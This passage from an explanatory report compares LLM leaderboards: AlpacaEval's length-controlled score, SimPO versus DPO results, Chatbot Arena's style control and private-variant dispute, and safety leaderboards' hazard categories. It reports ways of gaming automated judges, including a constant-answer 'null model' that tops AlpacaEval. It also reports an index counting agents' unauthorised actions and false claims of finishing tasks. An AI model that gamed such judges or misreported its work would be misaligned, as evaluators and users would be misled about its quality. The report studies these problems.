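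Scoring errors can also look like effects of alignment training. Hugging Face observed that chat versions sometimes scored much lower than their base models on the mathematics test, and suggested that chat training had made them too verbose. It made this observation eight months before the rescoring, so some of the drop may have come from the software rejecting correct answers because of their format.

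Keeping the separate "RL-tuned" label would have helped only a little. It would have made it easier to find models to compare, much as RewardBench's separate DPO type did, but comparing the two groups' averages would have been confounded in the same way as RewardBench's comparison of types.

The second version's data included two more useful columns, one naming each model's base model and another called "Generation". "Generation" seems to be an attempt to record how many rounds of fine-tuning or merging separate a model from its pretrained ancestor, which Fourrier had wished for in late 2023. With both columns, a researcher could match models to their parents and compare scores within a family, but would still have to read each model card to learn which method the developer had used.

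Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* recommended the leaderboard for finding the best base pretrained models in English, and sent people looking for chat models to Chatbot Arena. Even so, other organisers copied its categories. The data behind a Greek leaderboard, *greek contents*, uses the same combined chat label. It puts Google's gemma-2-9b-it under that label and the smaller gemma-2-2b-it under domain-specific fine-tuning, although "it" stands for instruction-tuned in both names. The table has other obvious errors, so the different labels are probably a mistake.

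### Closure and replacement

In a post of 14 March 2025, Hugging Face staff member burtenshaw described the leaderboard as "completed, retired, dead". burtenshaw presented its end as a chance to share the work, since many groups now maintained their own leaderboards and the field no longer had to rely on one company to evaluate every model. burtenshaw recommended Chatbot Arena for finding the best model, and specialised leaderboards for vision-language models, agents and reward models (RewardBench). Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the Open LLM Leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

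One user replied angrily that the alternatives mostly covered the large providers' own models, leaving independent developers nowhere to compare their training with official results. Hugging Face has since built a decentralised system that partly meets this objection. Its *Evaluate on the Hub* explains that anyone can add test results to a model's page, and the scores then appear on the benchmark's leaderboard. Badges show whether a result is verified or community-provided, but not how the developer trained the model.

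## AlpacaEval's length-controlled score

AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that Stanford researchers launched in 2023, ranks chat models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model. In March 2024, its maintainers switched the default score to one that estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. Several models trained with DPO or similar methods dropped in the ranking. But in the best-known paper on an alternative to DPO, the same method came first on both scores, and the choice of test mattered more than the correction for length.

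### Win rates and views

The test has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge compares the entrant's answer with the reference model's, presented in random order, and gives a probability that the entrant's is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so the reference model scores 50% against itself. According to PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the documentation for the leaderboard's software, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo has been both judge and reference model since version 2.0 came out on 3 January 2024. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, so researchers can test every model they train, which they couldn't do with human votes.

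Each entry has a status that the software can use to filter the ranking. An entry that a developer evaluates and submits is a "community" result. It becomes "verified" if a maintainer regenerates the answers and reruns the evaluation. By default, the software prints the "minimal" list, a short selection for quick comparison. For the first version of AlpacaEval, this list had nine models, including GPT-4, Claude and one model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but none trained with DPO. A researcher testing a new variant of DPO would have had to change the setting or add a DPO baseline.

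The maintainers offered verification only to models in the top five, because they lacked the resources to check the rest. The developer also had to supply temporary API keys and a script that ran without a local GPU. A company that already sells access to its model can do this more easily than a student with newly trained weights. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, the five highest ordinary entries in the last official ranking, from 27 December 2024, were all still community results.

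### Estimating the win rate at equal length

The judge in AlpacaEval's first version preferred the longer answer 68% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. The maintainers checked the judge against the choices of crowd workers, who preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, so they initially left the bias alone. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that entrants could then exploit the bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

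At first the site only warned visitors that the judges might favour longer outputs. An older version, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, displays this warning and shows each model's raw win rate next to its answer length. On 12 March 2024 the maintainers made a length-controlled win rate the default. A copy of the newer AlpacaEval page shows this score in the first column and the raw win rate in the second.

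Dubois and colleagues calculate the new score by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's past decisions. For model $m$, reference model $b$ and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\right).$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. The second is the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi_m$ measures how much length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so extra text counts for less once an answer is much longer than the other. The third term accounts for the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction for the reference model.

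After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results. Suppose the quality and difficulty terms sum to −0.8 for one instruction, $\phi_m$ is 0.6, and the entrant's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.46, and the predicted probability is 41.5%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the probability to 31.0%.

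The difficulty values come from one regression over all models. The other values are fitted separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change other models' scores. Dubois and colleagues also limited the size of $\phi_m$, because an entrant could otherwise cut its bad answers short so that the regression would attribute their poor results to length. When they tested this trick, a model with a raw win rate of 3.7% got a length-controlled score of 25.9% without the limit and 12.2% with it.

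Users had proposed alternatives to the regression, either dividing the win rate by a function of length or averaging separately over the cases where the entrant's answer was longer and those where it was shorter. The best version of the division method was less affected by shortened answers than the regression, but it agreed slightly less well with human votes.

The correction also assumes that gains associated with length don't reflect quality, and not everyone will agree. If training improves a model partly by teaching it to include useful detail, setting the length term to zero removes some of that real improvement from the score.

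### Agreement with human votes and changes in rank

Dubois and colleagues tested the corrected score against Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase has a p-value of 0.07, so it is likely but not certain to be real.

LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, found a lower correlation of 0.91 for the length-controlled score on 20 top models. That was about the same as for MT-Bench and below the 0.94 for LMSYS's own new benchmark, Arena-Hard. Part of the drop probably comes from comparing only strong models, as in the PPE experiment. LMSYS didn't report the raw score for the same 20 models, so we can't tell from its figures whether length control helped. The Arena's voters may also have rewarded length, and later that year LMSYS (2024) introduced a control for length and formatting in the Arena.

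Some models' ranks changed a great deal, as these entries from the ranking of 19 March 2024 show.

| Model | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

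Snorkel's DPO model led this version of GPT-4 by 19.1 points on raw win rate but trailed it by 0.2 points after the correction. A visitor in February could have concluded that preference training had lifted a small open model well above GPT-4, but by late March the leaderboard showed a tie. The order of the DPO and KTO models did not change.

Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained with human or simulated preferences lost the most, which they considered consistent with developers exploiting the length bias. But if the preference data, or the reward model used to rank it, favours long answers, a model trained on that data will write longer answers even if its developers aren't trying to raise its leaderboard score.

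### SimPO and the other alternatives to DPO

Two months after the change, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced a method that replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token. With $|y|$ as the number of tokens in a response, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

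SimPO needs no reference model because dividing by length offsets the lower probability of long responses. With the margin $\gamma$, the loss becomes small only when the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by a certain amount.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods in four settings. In the two Base settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on example conversations and then on a public preference dataset. In the two Instruct settings, they started from a finished chat model, had it write five responses to each prompt, and used the reward model PairRM to pick the best and worst. They reported both AlpacaEval scores.

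| Setting | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw | SimPO's raw lead | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | SimPO's length-controlled lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 12.5 | 20.8 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.9 | 34.8 | 9.9 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 15.5 | 20.3 | 4.8 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.9 | 40.5 | 2.6 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |

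SimPO had the highest score of all nine methods in every setting, on both measures. Length control reduced its lead over DPO in three settings and increased it in the fourth. The paper's abstract gives the lead as "up to 6.4 points", the largest length-controlled figure, although the largest raw lead was 9.9. So by May 2024, at least one team introducing a new method was using the corrected score as its headline result.

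The new score had more effect below first place. On Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO came second on the raw score with 28.8 and eighth of nine on the length-controlled score with 23.8. R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, beat ordinary DPO in only one setting on the raw score but in three on the length-controlled score. Most of those differences are under a point, which is too small to trust on 805 instructions, but one would expect a method designed to restrain length to compare better with DPO on a score that corrects for length.

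SimPO also restrains length, but an experiment by Meng and colleagues suggests that the new score did not favour it for that reason. When they removed SimPO's division by length on Mistral 7B Base, the length-controlled score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 and the raw score fell from 20.8 to 13.2. The model had started to write long, repetitive text, which lowered both scores.

The choice of test made a much larger difference. Meng and colleagues also ran Arena-Hard, which had no length correction, and the six tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard.

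| Setting | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Open LLM Leaderboard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | SimPO | SimPO | SimPO | KTO |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | SimPO | CPO | DPO |
| Llama 3 8B Base | SimPO | SimPO | SimPO | ORPO |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | SimPO | SimPO | CPO |

CPO's one win on Arena-Hard may be partly due to length, since its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's on average. On the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, SimPO never came first, and on Llama 3 8B Instruct it averaged lower than the model it started from. A reader who cared most about those abilities would have had little reason to choose it. AlpacaEval also does not test safety, and Meng and colleagues acknowledged that SimPO does not explicitly consider safety or honesty.

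Tuning may also favour SimPO in the comparison. Meng and colleagues searched ranges that allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. However, they tuned every method, which earlier papers had often neglected to do, and R-DPO also had 48 combinations but did not come close to SimPO on most scores.

The strongest SimPO model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 72.4 on the length-controlled measure, 17.4 points above GPT-4 Turbo. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, ranked its training responses. Human votes on Chatbot Arena confirmed the improvement but placed the model lower than its length-controlled score suggested. SimPO training moved Gemma from 36th to 25th place, making it the highest-ranked model there with under 10 billion parameters.

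### Later comparisons

The gap between SimPO and DPO was larger in a January 2026 comparison than in the original paper. Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0*, a page from a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for both methods and a newer one, GANPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO led DPO by 10.2 points on the raw score and 16.0 on the length-controlled score, compared with 2.6 and 4.4 in 2024.

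The length-controlled lead grew mostly because DPO scored 32.3 instead of 40.3. DPO's answers were also longer this time, averaging 2,041 characters, while SimPO's were about as long as before. SimPO therefore still led, but the size of its lead seems to depend heavily on the training data and on how well each team tunes DPO. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the SimPO version of GANPO led the DPO version by about 7 points on both scores.

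Other researchers have treated SimPO's advantage as settled. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as significantly better than DPO and other variants. The original evidence came from chat tests. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, SimPO beat DPO by less than a point in two of the four settings and trailed it by 5.1 and 7.1 points in the other two. A lead on a chat leaderboard seems to have become a general claim about the method, although there may have been other reasons to start from SimPO in *MDPO*.

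The default score did affect which model appeared at the top of the final leaderboard. Among the five leading ordinary entries that Klu lists, gemma-2-9b-it-WPO-HB, trained with another relative of DPO, had the highest raw win rate at 77.8%. On the length-controlled score it came fourth with 76.7%, behind a system that combines several of its own answers and scored 78.5%. The top four were within two points of one another on that score, so their order means little, even though the leaderboard showed only one of them in first place.

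### A constant answer with a top score

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested whether a high win rate requires useful answers. Its "null model" gave the same response to every instruction. It scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure, far above any ordinary entry, and reached top-ranked scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

A top score on these tests therefore doesn't prove that a model follows instructions. Length control reduces one known weakness of the judge but leaves others. The result doesn't show that any ordinary entrant cheated, or that the differences between honestly trained models are meaningless. Verification might not solve the problem either, because the judge can still be wrong even when it's confirmed that the model produced the answers and the judge gave the score.

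The maintainers included the null model in the official results with the label "(adversarial)". It still has the highest score in the data, so a model that answers nothing comes first for anyone who sorts the file by score without reading the names.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The public ranking has not changed since December 2024, but method papers still use the test. The GANPO results of January 2026 include both scores and the answer lengths. Wizwand's *Chat on AlpacaEval Length Controlled (test)* lists May 2026 results for G-Zero, another training method, under the length-controlled score alone. In late 2024, *RainbowPO*, which combines improvements from several DPO variants, had already described AlpacaEval 2 as "also called Length Controlled AlpacaEval", as if the benchmark and the correction were the same thing.

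In mid-2026, a Wizwand list of chat benchmarks included AlpacaEval 2.0 results added within about the previous two weeks, and even newer MT-Bench results. Klu recommends Arena-Hard and human votes as better-maintained alternatives. Some researchers have probably switched to those, but a list of recent results isn't enough to tell how many.

In August 2025, AlpacaEval's maintainers added an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge in place of GPT-4 Turbo. Scores from the two judges are not comparable, so researchers can't rank a new method against a DPO baseline copied from an older paper that used the other judge.

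## Chatbot Arena's categories and entry rules

Chatbot Arena ranks chat models by people's votes instead of an LLM judge's verdicts. In 2024 its organisers introduced an adjustment for length and formatting that moved one well-known model down 12 places. They also let developers test unreleased models in private and keep the version that voters liked best. In 2025 Meta advertised a high score from an unreleased version of Llama 4, and the organisers tightened their rules.

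Researchers at UC Berkeley started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena, and since early 2026 its name has been simply Arena.

### From votes to rankings

A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The organisers fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, giving each chat model $m$ a single score $\beta_m$ instead of scoring each response. Because the fit takes opponents into account, a model that wins 55% of its battles against strong rivals can rank above one that wins 65% against weak ones. The published scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

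The organisers also fit the statistical model to subsets of the votes, so each chatbot has many ranks. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists more than ten categories, including coding, mathematics and multilingual prompts. Coding held about 280,000 of the 1.5 million votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site narrowed Coding in October 2025 to exclude prompts that only looked like code, and applied the new rule to old votes as well. In November it added eight occupational categories, such as law and medicine, and an Expert category for the hardest 5.5% of prompts.

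Each entry shows the model's developer and licence, for example "Proprietary". Unlike RewardBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, the Arena doesn't label models by training method. Visitors can't filter for DPO models, so the site's grouping of entries could hardly push anyone from DPO towards reinforcement learning. Any influence on alignment research more likely comes from what voters prefer.

### Style control

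On 28 August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, partly to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS added four style features to the regression: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The chance that A beats B becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right),$$

where $z_k$ is a normalised version of $(f_A-f_B)/(f_A+f_B)$ and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two answers' values for feature $k$. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Before normalisation, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02.

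The coefficients $\gamma_k$ capture the variation in votes that style can explain, and the leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone. All models share the same four coefficients, unlike in AlpacaEval's length control.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised differences have a standard deviation of one, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes against an equally good rival, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the Arena's scale. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

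| Model | Overall | Overall, style control | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Four of these models shared sixth place in the original overall ranking, but with style control they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. Rankings also depended on the prompt category. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth on the default page, but Anthropic could have truthfully advertised it as joint first.

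Like AlpacaEval's correction, style control can remove real improvements along with the bias. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

Style control began as an optional view, and it is unclear exactly when it became the default. The switch probably happened before July 2025, because the changelog covers methodology since that month and has no entry for it. According to the changelog, the organisers returned the Search leaderboard to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" by default on 26 August 2025 because style had different effects there, so style control must have been the default on at least some other leaderboards by then.

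The organisers have since used the same technique for other biases. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, so the organisers added a term for each bias.

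### Private variants and the best of several scores

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They combined public voting data, leaderboard update records, and battles they collected from the site themselves. The data covered 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and the team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared in few battles.

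Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard from January to March 2025. Meta tested another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Academic labs tested no private variants. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy that let a developer test many variants at once, publish the best one and keep the other scores private.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the policy had been public since March 2024. The May 2024 version (LMSYS, 2024) states that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. It doesn't mention testing many variants of one model at the same time, which LMArena promised to add.

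Publishing the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the variants are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and each test gives either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A single test averages 1200. With two tests, the better result is 1210 three times out of four, so the published score averages 1205. With five tests, it averages about 1209.

Real errors have no such limit. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top scorer among 10 identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average, and the top scorer among 27 about 20 points too high.

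New votes gradually reduce this kind of error. If the winner was 20 points too high after 1,000 votes and then receives 3,000 new ones, its combined score will be only about 5 points too high. In its own simulation based on real Arena data, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, although more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena objected that the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differed. That objection seems right, and neither figure is a good estimate of what Meta gained.

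Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the test doesn't show a difference between the copies. But the test was meant to show that a developer could publish the 1069 and discard the 1052.

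In a second test, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena argued that a benchmark should find a developer's best version. According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues answered that versions often differ in ability and that LMArena was unrealistic to assume otherwise. If voters really prefer one version, more votes will not remove its advantage. Whether that advantage is a problem depends on whether voters prefer the substance of the version's answers or their style.

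LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that Cohere had tested nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge that the organisers chose the winners. It doesn't explain why academic labs submitted no variants, though they may not have known they could.

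### Who gets the Arena's data

The Arena's prompts and votes are useful for training, and Singh and colleagues found that most went to a few developers. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

Some developers got more data from the Arena than others because their models appeared in more battles and because they had access to more of the data from those battles. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena responded that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena also receives every prompt sent to it, whereas developers whose models run on someone else's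 servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

LMArena rejected the estimate for open models and put their share at 40.9%, objecting that the estimate left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues had counted those separately, as open-weight. Their two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so most of this dispute is about which models to call "open".

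To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

LMArena replied that the 112% gain is not evidence about the Arena itself, because Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge instead of human voters. The objection is fair. Although LMArena's team had promoted Arena-Hard for its close agreement with the Arena's ranking, that agreement doesn't prove that a model trained on Arena data would make the same gain with human voters.

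Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the organisers had officially retired only 47. About 64% of the models that disappeared without notice were open-weight or open-source. When a model rarely appears, its score depends on old prompts and opponents, so it becomes harder to compare with newer models' scores. LMArena did not dispute these counts and promised to mark retired models clearly.

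### Llama 4 and the later rules

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, weeks before the paper came out. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score put Maverick in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the tested version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one the public could download.

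LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It said that Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Rank may be a poor measure of how much the two versions differ. The Decoder warned that the score differences between neighbouring models were often marginal. The released Maverick also did fairly well on an index of general capability, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at release. Meta's extra tuning evidently appealed to voters, but nobody outside the company can tell from the ranking which training method Meta used.

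The rules changed over the following year. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena explicitly allowed developers to test several private variants and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July 2025. In September 2025 it began marking scores that originated in anonymous testing as "preliminary" until the released model had collected enough new votes. LMArena had first proposed flagging a score only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, so the final rule covers more entries.

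Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), was last updated in April 2026. Its rule on unreleased models directly addresses what Meta did. A developer that wants a model on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

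The organisers adopted only some of the changes that Singh and colleagues had recommended.

| Recommendation | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No; developers still receive private results |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal sampling, with more battles for new and leading models |
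| List every retired model | Yes, since 15 June 2025 |

Since July 2025 the organisers have also given less weight to battles between frequently shown models. This stops heavy sampling from distorting the scores, but the developers of those models still collect more data.

### Tuning for human votes

Llama 4 is the clearest documented case of a developer tuning a model for Arena voters. Private testing can let voters influence a model less directly. Singh and colleagues point out that developers often end up with several candidate models of similar overall ability but different post-training. If a developer releases the one voters prefer, the votes have influenced which alignment training the released model received, even though it was never trained on them. This resembles best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of responses.

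Arena's researchers now treat a higher place on the leaderboard as a goal of training. In October 2026, Arena described a method for training image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with scores from explicit criteria. The method raised the open model FLUX.2-dev to second place on the text-to-image leaderboard. A month later, the team reported gaining 50 Arena points through reinforcement learning with a reward model that judges applications by using them.

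The votes also affect how researchers judge alignment tools. In the PPE experiment, for example, a reward model counted as good if Arena voters liked the chat model trained with it.

It is harder to establish whether voters' tastes have changed how models behave. Chen and colleagues introduced their control for emotional tone after noticing that recent models on the Arena seemed more expressive than older ones. Developers may have been trying to win votes, but they may also have found that their own users liked warmer answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences, which many new preference-training methods rely on, did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. That is a warning about training on preferences, but it concerns LLM judges rather than the Arena's human voters.

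Once style control became the default, long, heavily formatted answers should have helped a model's ranking less. It would be good evidence of an effect on training if new models gave shorter answers after the switch, while models whose developers ignored the Arena did not. None of the organisers' or critics' studies described here makes that comparison.

In July 2026 Arena tried to measure factual accuracy, which voters often overlook. It took a sample of battles, extracted the claims in each response that could be checked online and had search agents estimate how likely each claim was to be true. The response with the higher average estimate wins the factuality comparison. A model is not penalised for making no claims, but it still has to win human votes because factuality counts for only 25% of the combined ranking.

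Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or stayed level, Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 dropped sharply. Across all models, popularity with voters and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, so a developer that tuned only for votes would have little assurance that its model would become more truthful.

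The combined ranking was off by default. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a visitor had to open the filters, choose "Corrections" and then select "Factuality". Developers who cared about their rank on the default leaderboard therefore had little reason to train for the combined ranking.

### Investors and an alignment leaderboard

In 2024, LMSYS said the Arena was funded only by donations of money and computing credits. The team formed a company in 2025 and promised to stay neutral. That September it launched a paid service that uses the community's votes to analyse models for AI developers and other businesses, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

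Investors put $150 million into Arena in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and another $200 million in October, at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the second round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Its ranking software is public, which makes it harder for Arena to favour a customer unnoticed, but paying customers may still learn more than others about what voters like.

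By November 2026 the site had separate leaderboards for chat, code, images, video and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The site no longer relies only on votes. The agent leaderboards use signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether the model completed the task.

On 8 October 2026, the day it announced its latest investment, Arena added an Alignment Index, its first category named for alignment. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and counts actions the user had not authorised, misattributed facts or statements, and false claims to have finished a task. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the first ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

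Until 30 September 2026, Arena's "Steerability" score measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, while one that got everything right the first time earned none. A developer training for this score would have had good reason to improve how its model responded to corrections, but no reason to reduce how often it needed them. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

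## Hazard categories on safety leaderboards

Safety leaderboards divide unwanted behaviour into categories such as violent crime, hate and fraud, and score chat models on each. AILuminate uses a hazard list written by its organisers, AIR-Bench takes its categories from laws and company policies, and HELM Safety combines existing tests. Their rankings can still agree closely. The leaderboards differ more in how they score responses. A response that passes on one can fail on another, and only HELM Safety scores wrongful refusals.

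### Where the categories come from

AILuminate belongs to MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers known for its speed tests of AI systems. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories. An open working group, mostly researchers and engineers, chose them by consensus.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
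| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Specialised advice (health, legal, financial, electoral), sexual content |

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories from eight government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies. It breaks these documents down into 314 specific risks, which it groups into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, and finally into four. A model's score is the share of risky requests that it refuses.

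Stanford's *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) covers six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It averages scores from five published tests, chosen with the help of surveys of the field.

| Test | What a model has to do |
|---|---|
| BBQ | Answer questions about people without relying on stereotypes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refuse 100 plainly harmful requests |
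| HarmBench | Refuse harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Stay harmless when people try to provoke harmful answers |
| XSTest | Answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and refuse harmful ones |

AILuminate leaves out bias and environmental impact, and HELM Safety's six risks don't include privacy or professional advice. AIR-Bench contains only risks that a government or company had already written down. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that AIR-Bench's organisers don't specify which risks might emerge outside those institutions.

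The lists can also differ on what counts as a safe answer. Suppose a user asks how to get out of a lease, and a model gives detailed legal advice with a warning to consult a lawyer. AILuminate accepts this response because its rule for specialised advice requires only a disclaimer. Under AIR-Bench's general rule, detailed help with a risky request scores zero even with a disclaimer, although the exact instructions to the LLM judge vary by category. In 2024 even Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused less than 20% of AIR-Bench's requests for advice in regulated industries. A developer could raise a model's AILuminate score by training it to add disclaimers, but would probably have to train it to refuse such requests to raise its AIR-Bench score.

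### How MLCommons revised its list

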